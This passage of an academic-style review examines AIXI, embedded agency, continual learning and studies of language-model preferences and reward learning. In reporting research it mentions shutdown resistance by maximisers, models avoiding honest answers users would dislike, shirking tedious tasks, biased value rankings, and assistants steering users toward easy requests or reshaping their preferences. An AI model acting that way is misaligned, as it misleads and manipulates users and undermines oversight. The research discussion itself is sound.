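where *ε* is any small number they like. With *ε* = 0.1, AIXI expects at most 0.091 from disobeying, so it obeys as long as it expects more than 0.1 from obeying. No amount of experience will free it, because the normal world and the threatening one look identical to an agent that never disobeys. In one of their examples, AIXI earns 1 for every digit it predicts correctly in a string of zeros and ones, and the rule gets every third digit right. AIXI follows it and scores a third, while someone tossing a coin would score a half.

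The result also undermines the proofs that AIXI was optimal. In 2012 Hutter had listed as one of its merits that it was *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. He and Leike now proved that every agent has this property, including one that never does anything. For any two agents that behave differently, there is a computable world that gives a reward of 1 forever after the first agent's choice and 0 forever after the second's. AIXI does get the highest average reward over all computable worlds if the average uses AIXI's own weights. With other weights it can come close to the lowest possible score, and the agent that does nothing can come close to the highest.

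These weights look rigged, and Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind them are unnatural, but it is surprisingly hard to say why. Requiring that an acceptable machine can run a standard machine's programs with only a short translator doesn't exclude the machine in the example, which needs at most four extra bits when *ε* = 0.1. Translating the other way takes more bits because the translator has to contain the rule, but it is still short if the rule is simple. The requirement also leaves someone to choose the standard machine.

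More exploration would help AIXI escape. Tor Lattimore designed an agent that explores enough to approach the best available reward, on average over time, in any computable world. To do this, it must sometimes take actions that it expects will lose it a great deal of reward. It can also meet the standard by falling into a trap it can never leave, since the best reward available inside the trap may be easy to get.

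Savage's axioms don't supply the probabilities. Hutter hoped to fill this gap with a preference for simple worlds, but simplicity turned out to depend on a choice that the theory leaves open. Leike and Hutter therefore conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence. Researchers can still use it to compare machines once they have agreed on how to weight the possible worlds. If they haven't, two of them could rank the same pair of machines in opposite orders without either making a mistake.

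### An agent inside its world

Even with well-chosen weights, AIXI is a strange target for a real machine, which has to be part of its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses the buttons but isn't part of the game. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast such a player, Alexei, with Emmy, who lives in the world she is trying to change. Alexei can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. Emmy can't do this with her world because she is smaller than it. A complete model of the world would include a complete model of Emmy, which would be as big as she is and leave no room for the rest.

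AIXI's list of possible worlds includes only computable ones. AIXI itself isn't computable, so the list leaves out every world that contains another AIXI. A firm faces a similar difficulty when its rivals think about it as hard as it thinks about them.

Bayesian learners usually assume that the truth is somewhere on their list, an assumption called *realizability*. Suppose that a coin is fair, but a learner considers only two possibilities, that it lands heads 40% of the time or 60%, and starts out giving them equal weight. After *H* heads and *T* tails, she favours 60% over 40% by odds of

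$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{H-T}$$

If 55 of the first 100 tosses are heads, which is quite ordinary for a fair coin, the odds are about 58 to 1, so she is 98% sure of something false. Tails will eventually pull far enough ahead to make her just as sure of the opposite, and she will keep switching forever. Her forecasts are more reliable than her beliefs. If she scores them by the logarithm of the probability she gave to each result, her total score never falls more than one bit behind that of the better of her two hypotheses. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that a learner whose hypotheses don't include the truth may also misjudge averages and causes, and that proofs that AIXI acts well, as opposed to predicting well, assume that its hypotheses do include the truth.

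They accept that a theory like AIXI can be useful even if nobody could ever run it, but they think Emmy faces problems that are different in kind from Alexei's. Suppose she can choose a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note, and knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the five. However fast her computer is, she can't calculate what would probably follow from taking the ten, because she would have to divide by the probability that she takes it, which is zero.

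Some of these problems have partial solutions. Wyeth and Hutter studied a version of AIXI that treats its own actions as part of what it has to predict. They proved that it can fail to learn even a trivial world in which the reward always equals the action, although a corrected version learns every deterministic world. The failure requires a particular sequence of actions, which the agent might never choose. They prefer reflective AIXI, which can include other agents like itself among the possibilities it considers. Its main limitation, they say, is that it still assumes unlimited computation.

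### Following the present

Other researchers accept that the machine will be too small for its world and ask how it should learn. Designers of learning programs usually want them to *converge*, or settle on the best fixed solution. The alternative is *tracking*, where the program keeps adjusting to recent experience, for instance by using a constant step size. *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) showed that tracking can beat every converging method even in a world that never changes.

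Suppose a robot is on a ring of twenty tiles, ten black in a row followed by ten white. At each step it moves one tile left or right at random and forecasts the colour of the next tile. It can store only one number, its current estimate of the chance of black. The best fixed estimate is 50%, since half the tiles are black. But a robot that has just seen several black tiles is probably in the middle of the black stretch. The table gives the average squared error of some forecasts, and the last column gives the errors when the colours alternate from tile to tile instead.

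| Forecast | Ten black, then ten white | Alternating colours |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Constant gain of 0.5 | 0.077 | 0.44 |
| Same colour as the last tile | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| From a map and the robot's exact position | 0.05 | 0 |

In the first ring, tracking cuts the error by more than two-thirds, even though the tiles never change color. The ring seems to change because the robot can store only one number. A robot with enough memory for a map and its own position would have nothing left to track, and would make errors only at the borders, where it can't predict which way it will step next.

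The last column shows that the benefit of tracking depends on temporal coherence, the term Koop (2008) uses in *Investigating Experience* for the tendency of experience to stay much the same over short periods. When the colours alternate, the recent past is a bad guide and the robot would do better not to track. Koop also tested a method that lets a program adjust its own learning rate. The method found the best rate whether or not experience was coherent, but it made a large difference only when experience was coherent.

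Sutton and his colleagues found the same advantage in the board game Go. Their program judged a position by adding up weights for small patterns of stones, and no single set of weights is right for every position that can arise. A program that keeps adjusting its weights during a game can fit them to the positions it is likely to meet next, even if the new weights would be wrong in most other games. Koop calls the improvement over the best fixed weights dramatic.

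### Problems that never end

David Abel and colleagues turned this idea into a definition in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Roughly, a problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if the best agents never stop learning. To make this precise, they begin with a set Λ of available agents and a smaller set Λ_B of fixed behaviours that an agent might settle on. If *v*(*λ*, *e*) is how well agent *λ* does in environment *e*, the best agents are

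$$\Lambda^{*}=\arg\max_{\lambda\in\Lambda} v(\lambda,e)$$

and the problem is continual if none of them ever settles on a behaviour in Λ_B. Nothing in this definition requires the environment to change. The first ring is a continual problem for robots that can store one number, if the fixed behaviours are constant forecasts. It isn't one for robots with a map, if rules that use the map count as fixed behaviours.

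In "The Big World Hypothesis and Its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence" (2024), Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton claim that in many learning problems the world is vastly larger than the agent. The agent can't perceive the whole state of the world or store the right action for every state, so it must rely on approximations and keep revising them. Javed and Sutton expect this to remain true however fast computers become. One reason to agree is that the rest of the world gets faster computers too. A trading program with twice the memory, for example, trades against other programs whose memory has also doubled.

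This is a hypothesis about which problems matter, and it plainly doesn't describe every problem. Noughts and crosses has fewer than 6,000 positions, and a cheap calculator could store the right move for each. Learning methods for big worlds are also difficult to test in a laboratory, where the worlds are small. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) complain that the usual tests change in unnatural ways and don't reflect the difference in size between agent and world.

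Researchers often create that difference by limiting the agent's memory or computation. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) object that such limits can be ad hoc. They prefer to derive the limit from the agent's situation, as Demski and Garrabrant do with Emmy. If the agent is part of the computation that makes up its environment, the environment has more capacity than the agent, however large the agent grows.

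### Networks that lose the ability to learn

The standard way of training neural networks may not work for an agent that should never stop learning. Engineers usually train a network once and then stop. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024), Dohare, Hernandez Garcia and colleagues showed that networks trained on a long series of new tasks can gradually lose the ability to learn, which they call a loss of plasticity. This differs from the better-known problem of forgetting old tasks.

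In one series, each task was to tell two kinds of photographs apart. According to an earlier version of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), the network's accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a much simpler linear network. The later tasks were no harder, so the network must have deteriorated.

Part of the explanation is that units in the network stop learning. A common kind of unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs zero if the total is negative. Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error. If a unit outputs zero for every example, small changes to its weights don't affect the error, so training leaves them as they are. Over thousands of tasks, more and more units can "die" in this way.

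Dohare and his colleagues proposed *continual backpropagation*, which regularly gives new random weights to a few of the least useful units. If it replaces one unit in ten thousand after each example, a layer of a thousand units gets a new one about every ten examples. The new units serve much the same purpose as the newcomers in March's simulated organisation. The method kept the networks learning for as long as the researchers ran them, and the researchers concluded that lasting learning needs a random component that standard training lacks.

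Their results are good evidence that random replacement works, but weaker evidence that it is necessary. The 2023 version reported that keeping the weights small eased the problem substantially. Alex Lewandowski and others have since kept networks trainable without random replacement, by controlling how strongly each layer can amplify its inputs. The tasks also changed abruptly, which Kumar and his colleagues criticize as unnatural, so we may learn little from the rate of decline about a machine whose surroundings change gradually.

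By the end of 2025, researchers had several useful remedies for plasticity loss but no general cure, and remedies that worked in one setting didn't always work in another. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested programs that learn only from their own latest behaviour. Several methods that had worked elsewhere failed, and some did worse than no remedy at all, though methods that continually regenerate parts of the network helped consistently. In 2025 Hongyao Tang and colleagues traced some of the loss to the way learning from one batch of examples alters the network's answers to others, and found that reducing this effect helped. In December 2025 Lewandowski and colleagues still reported that the usual nonlinear deep networks had trouble continuing to adapt in their embedded setting, while deep linear networks adapted better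 as they grew.

### Whether the best adaptive agent is still an ideal

A defender of optimisation can reply that none of this requires abandoning the optimum. Abel and his colleagues begin their definition by finding the best agents. We can calculate the best constant gain for the first ring of tiles, which is about 0.5. The robot's updating rule also stays the same while the number it stores changes. Whether we call the robot a learner that never settles or a fixed program with a memory depends on what we count as a fixed behaviour. A language model can also adapt to a conversation while its weights stay the same, because each answer depends on the text so far.

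This optimum is again bounded optimality, but that doesn't make AIXI a good target. An ideal learner facing an unchanging ring would eventually find the right map and stop revising it. If a designer makes the one-number robot stop revising its estimate too, its error rises from 0.077 to 0.25. The best behaviour for a small agent isn't a rougher version of the best behaviour for a large one, and it can change completely when the agent gets more memory or the tiles change colour.

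Someone also has to calculate the relative optimum, and we could calculate the best gain because we could see the whole ring. Demski and Garrabrant raise this objection to a theory by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, which defines an embedded agent's intelligence from the viewpoint of a designer outside reality who chooses which agent to put into it. Although human engineers are outside the machines they build, they are in the same world as those machines and are also much smaller than that world.

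Engineers have one advantage over psychologists, who have to estimate how much time and effort thinking takes. Engineers know how much memory a machine has and how fast it runs, but they don't know the environment. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research (2022)*, a research programme that Sutton co-wrote, leaves part of that problem to the machine, which should learn slowly about whatever seems stable and faster about whatever starts to change. The designer then has to choose a method for detecting change instead of a learning rate. This is safer in an uncertain world, but the method still has to suit the kinds of change the machine will meet.

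## Judging and modelling artificial agents by rationality axioms, 2017–2026

Some researchers expect capable machines to end up close to the unbounded ideal even if no designer aims for it. In 2007 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a machine that violates the axioms of expected utility can be exploited, and that a sufficiently capable machine would prevent this and so behave like an expected-utility maximiser. His argument resembles the as-if argument about firms, with exploiters in place of competitors. People who accept it often worry about such machines because they think a maximiser is likely to gather resources and resist being switched off.

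### The egg and the album

A trader can take money from someone with circular preferences by charging him for a series of trades, each to an option he prefers, that ends where he began. It is harder to make this kind of argument for completeness, the requirement that an agent can compare any two prospects. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still has none when a dollar is added to the egg. The agent has a *preferential gap* between the two. If it were exactly indifferent, the extra dollar would make it prefer the egg.

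The agent starts with the egg and a dollar, and a trader makes two offers:

1. The trader offers the album for the egg and the dollar. The agent doesn't prefer what it has, so it may accept.
2. The trader offers the egg, without the dollar, for the album. The agent doesn't prefer the album to the egg, so it may accept again.

The agent now has the egg but no dollar, which it ranks below what it started with.

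In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, pointed out that the agent's preferences don't force it to accept both offers. It can follow the rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Thornley showed that this rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance and it can reason backwards from the last one.

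He also checked the theorems people usually cite. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not cover exploitation. The Dutch book theorems do, but they concern beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem connects maximisation with avoiding needless losses, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money pumps for all the axioms, but those for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness.

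Defenders of coherence arguments reply that Thornley demands too much of a coherence theorem. They use the term more loosely, for any theorem stating that an agent that avoids a certain kind of self-inflicted loss must be consistent in a certain way. johnswentworth (2024), in *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, argues that coherence has substantial consequences, at least in a simple environment. This defence of the theorems is reasonable, but the prediction about capable machines depends on all the axioms holding at once.

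In any one run of trades, an agent that follows Thornley's rule still looks like a utility maximiser. In the first run, it gave up the egg and the dollar for the album and then kept the album, as if it valued the album more than the other two together. In another run, it might start with the album and swap it for the egg alone. No single utility function for eggs and albums fits both runs unless it also depends on the order of events.

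Allowing utility to depend on the whole history makes the prediction true but uninformative. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites Rohin Shah and others for the point that any behaviour, even doing nothing, maximises some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to every history in which the machine does what it actually does and 0 to the rest. Biologists face the same danger when they redescribe an animal's options until its choices look consistent. To predict that a machine will resist being switched off, a researcher has to know what its utility depends on, and the axioms don't specify this.

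### Language models with a budget

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 divide budgets between two goods in tasks about risk, time, sharing and food. Economists can check whether such choices are consistent without knowing what the chooser likes. Suppose a shopper has €10. When tea costs €1 and coffee €2, she buys two teas and four coffees, and when the prices are reversed she buys four teas and two coffees. Each time she could have bought the other basket for €8, so her choices imply that she prefers each basket to the other. The usual score is the fraction to which we must shrink her budgets to remove the contradiction. Hers is 0.8, and a shopper who never contradicts herself scores 1.

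GPT-3.5's average score was above 0.997 in every kind of task, higher than people's. Still, most subjects in the experiment reported in *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) came close to consistency, though only 13% made no contradictory choices.

A perfect score is easy to get, since a shopper who always spends half her money on each good earns one without comparing any baskets. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that the GPT tests used only two goods and fairly few budgets. It also cites a 2025 study by Wen, who found that telling a model to act as an "economist" or a "biotechnology expert" made its choices much less consistent. The economic theory assumes a single agent facing explicit budgets, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes. If changing a model's role changes its choices, a researcher may be testing several agents rather than one.

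### Five hundred outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ran a much broader test. They drew pairs from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 language models choose between them. They then fitted a model in which the utility of outcome *x* varies from one occasion to the next around an average, with variance *σ*ₓ²:

$$\text{chance of choosing } x \text{ over } y=\Phi(d/s),\qquad s^2=\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2$$

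Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *d* is the average utility of *x* minus that of *y*. If the average utilities of two outcomes differ by one unit and each variance is ½, the language model should choose the outcome with the higher average 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a model chose at random between the options in each pair. Larger models' utilities for lotteries were also closer to the expected utilities of the prizes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the rankings were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

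More recent models show a similar trend. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested twenty models, including GPT-5.4, and made them start on the tasks they chose. More capable models had stronger preferences, with fewer cycles among them. Models picked the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answers the asker would not want to hear.

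The order of the options strongly influenced several of these models. To deal with such effects, Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and combined the results, but this can hide large differences between models. Suppose one model chooses *x* over *y* 60% of the time in either order, while another always chooses *x* when it comes first but only 20% of the time when it comes second. Both average 60%, so they look identical in the combined data. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that a model's consistency about economic content is distinct from its insensitivity to economically irrelevant details.

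### One ranking or several

A model's choices can be free of cycles in nearly all triples of options even though no single ranking explains them well. Suppose a model chooses *A* over *B* 80% of the time and *B* over *C* 70% of the time. *Strong stochastic transitivity* then requires it to choose *A* over *C* at least 80% of the time. If it chooses *A* over *C* only 60% of the time, it violates this condition without forming a cycle.

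*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that such failures were statistically significant for every model and set of questions in the study. They were too large to be explained by a single ranking with the same kind of random noise for every option. The paper proposes instead that a model has several rankings, like March's firm with its profits and market share.

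This is a serious challenge to the single ranking, but it doesn't quite refute the formula that Mazeika and colleagues used, which lets some outcomes be noisier than others. Suppose *A* is always worth 2, *B* is always worth 1, and *C* is worth 3 on 30% of occasions and 0 on the rest. A chooser with these utilities picks *A* over *B* every time and *B* over *C* 70% of the time, but picks *A* over *C* only 70% of the time, so unequal noise alone can break the condition. To decide between the two explanations, researchers need to compare how well each predicts new choices.

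### Whether the rankings motivate anything

Even a ranking that predicts a model's choices well may have no influence on anything else the model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The fitted rankings correctly predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translate from Chinese. If a model's work won a competition, a sponsor would fund something the model had ranked high in one version of each task and low in the other. Other language models judged the work without seeing the prizes.

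| Difference between the two versions | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked prize instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An added plea to do well | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause as the prize instead of no prize | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance, with a confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%, so any effect of the ranking on quality was small. The models could do better work, because a plea for effort improved it. Perhaps they gave the promised prize little weight because nothing indicated that it was real. But they did worse work for harmful causes, so the prizes had some effect. A researcher who finds an alarming ranking therefore can't assume that the model will work harder to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest.

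*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) describes a related case in which agents exploring a virtual environment departed from their stated preferences when the environment contained rewards.

### Failures that do not repeat

The coherence argument suggests that a dangerous machine would consistently pursue the wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail consistently. They gave each model the same problem at least thirty times and split its error into squared bias and variance. Statisticians split forecasting errors in the same way, but here the variation comes from one model's repeated answers instead of from new samples of data.

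For a yes-or-no question with squared error, the split looks like this:

| Chance of a right answer | Error | From bias | From variance | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |

Hägele and colleagues call the last column error-incoherence. They measured it for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share of error from variance stayed level or rose with model size, although the researchers call this trend noisy.

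In the table, the share of variance equals the chance of a right answer, so it can rise just because a model that always failed now sometimes succeeds. This makes the finding about size hard to interpret. The finding about length is stronger, since models were less accurate on the questions that took them longest. The researchers also split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half, and found that the longer answers were much less consistent but about as accurate.

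Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced systems to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, their tasks had known right answers, and they believe the models' training objectives fitted those tasks well. They worry that bias would dominate where developers reward the wrong thing. The models they tested all date from the first half of 2025, and much more capable ones have appeared since.

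### Learning what people want

Developers also use the ideal to model the people from whom machines learn. A common way to train a language model is to show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. The developers fit a reward function to these judgments, then train the model to produce answers that score highly. To get from choices to rewards, they usually assume that people are noisy maximisers:

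$$P(c)=\frac{e^{\beta U(c)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta U(b)}}$$

This *softmax* formula has the same form as Icard's model of an agent that gives up some utility to think, with *β* in place of 1/*c*. Suppose tea is worth 2 to someone and coffee is worth 1. If *β* is 0, she chooses at random. If *β* is 1, she picks tea 73% of the time, and if it is 3, she picks it 95% of the time. Given *β*, a machine can use how often she picks tea to calculate how much more she likes it than coffee.

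The formula accounts for random mistakes but not for habits. Suppose a man wants to take the stairs for his health but takes the lift out of habit. A machine using the formula compares two hypotheses, that the lift is worth one unit more to him than the stairs or one unit less. With *β* = 1, each ride multiplies the odds that he prefers the lift by *e*, or about 2.7. If the machine starts with even odds, ten rides raise them to about 22,000 to 1 that he prefers the lift.

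Combining the judgments of people who are each consistent can also produce an inconsistent group preference. If three people rank three answers *x*–*y*–*z*, *y*–*z*–*x* and *z*–*x*–*y*, a majority prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that no reward function can represent this group preference.

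Some newer systems use a language model to turn a person's description of her tastes into numbers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether such judgments fit one stable dollar value for each item. If they did, a model that preferred a toaster at $30 to a kettle at $20 would still prefer the toaster if both prices rose by $5. This test is stricter than the axioms, since a shopper short of money might sensibly switch to the kettle at the higher prices.

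### One act, opposite goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a machine cannot find a better model of human error by watching the man in the lift. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what he wants, and a *planner* *p*, which turns his wants into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*).

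Suppose a man in a canteen takes the soup and leaves the salad. At least three descriptions fit:

| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Soup | Takes what he wants most |
| Salad | Takes what he wants least |
| Neither in particular | Takes the soup whatever he wants |

Watching someone for longer doesn't reveal their reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and even then, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

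It seems natural to choose the simplest description, but this doesn't help either. Let −*p* be the planner that does what *p* would do with the opposite reward. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)$$

A program for the second description therefore needs little more than two extra minus signs, so it is almost as short as a program for the first. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true description of a person is longer than absurd ones like those in the table, because it has to specify the strength of each bias. They call this last claim a conjecture and support it with informal arguments. As with AIXI, the length of a description depends on the programming language.

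People nevertheless judge one another's goals and mistakes constantly, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. The softmax formula includes one such assumption, because it rules out anyone who tends to choose what he wants least. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer to assume that people are resource-rational, and to give more weight to decisions people have thought about for longer. That would help with the man who takes the lift without thinking. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that such an approach will work in practice, because it is extremely difficult and assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

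This limits how far anyone can follow Dosi and colleagues in dropping the benchmark. A researcher can describe the man's habit without deciding whether it is a mistake, but a machine meant to help him has to decide whether to call the lift or suggest the stairs. To do that, it needs some standard for separating his goals from his errors, though that standard need not be the unbounded ideal.

### The case against preferences as the target

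Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the problem lies deeper than the model of error, in the assumption that a utility function can represent what people value. Someone choosing between staying poor in a democracy and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom may find neither option better, yet not think them equally good. A utility function cannot represent this judgment, because it must score one option higher or both the same. She also has reasons for her preferences, and a machine that learned only the preferences could not predict how she would judge something new. They propose to model her in three stages, in which she evaluates the options by several standards, weighs the standards against one another where she can, and then decides.

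They also reject the ideal as a design target. They cite Adam Bales, who argues that behaving as a maximiser can have serious drawbacks for a machine and bring only limited benefits, and Modibo Camara, who showed that many utility functions are too hard to maximise consistently. Most existing AI systems are tools that work on one bounded task at a time. The difficult case is a general assistant that understands its users and keeps working from one request to the next.

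Suppose such an assistant earns 1 on average for an easy request and 0.4 for a hard one. If it maximises its total reward over ten requests, it gains up to six points by persuading its user to ask only easy questions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that it should rank outcomes only when they involve the same sequence of requests. It would then do its best with each request and have no reason to steer the user towards easy ones. It would have a gap between outcomes with different sequences, like the agent with the egg and the album. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale, and they don't claim that a maximiser can never be safe.

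They propose that developers align each system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than with preferences, and that the people affected agree on those standards. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people partly form their preferences while using such systems. A system judged only by how well it satisfies preferences can therefore do well by changing what its users want.

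Defenders of the rational-choice model can reply that a false description of people may still be useful. *GARP-EFM* (2026) describes a forecasting model that its developers trained further on invented shoppers who maximised utility perfectly. The extra training reduced the model's error in predicting real people's purchases by 17% to 18% over five to fifteen periods, and by 31% for the next period, although most of those people violated the conditions that the invented shoppers satisfied. This improvement over the original model doesn't by itself show that perfect maximisers were the best shoppers to invent. But it does support using the ideal as a starting assumption when data are scarce, as the baker did when she treated her two shops as the same.

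They can also point out that standards for a good assistant will conflict. An assistant that must be both honest and kind needs a way to choose when it can't be both. If it always trades one against the other at a fixed rate, it has something very like a utility function, but it may not if the rate depends on the situation or if it sometimes asks the user to decide.

### Recording how behaviour changes

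An adaptive description of a language model would record how its choices change with the task, the wording and the surroundings. Zhou and Ackerman's table gives a small example by showing which changes in a prompt affect the quality of the work. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), models expressed different cultural preferences when the researchers changed the number of points on a rating scale, asked for comparisons instead of separate ratings, or asked for reasons. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that writing the prompt in a country's language can bring a model's answers closer to public opinion there.

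Some of these changes may be good adaptation. Someone who asks a question in Japanese probably knows Japan, so a different answer may suit them better. A choice that depends on the order of two options is harder to defend, because the order carries no information about which is better. A ranking of outcomes cannot distinguish the two cases, because it leaves out the conditions in which the model made each choice.

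A complete record would be very large, however. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and presenting each pair in ten wordings and two orders would produce about 2.5 million cases. Mazeika and colleagues summarised the pairs with an average and a variance for each outcome. Researchers can keep the model small and still account for the conditions, as Wang and colleagues did when they fitted a separate term for each model's position bias. Researchers could also add terms for the role, the language and the kind of task, and keep those that improve predictions for prompts not used in the fitting.
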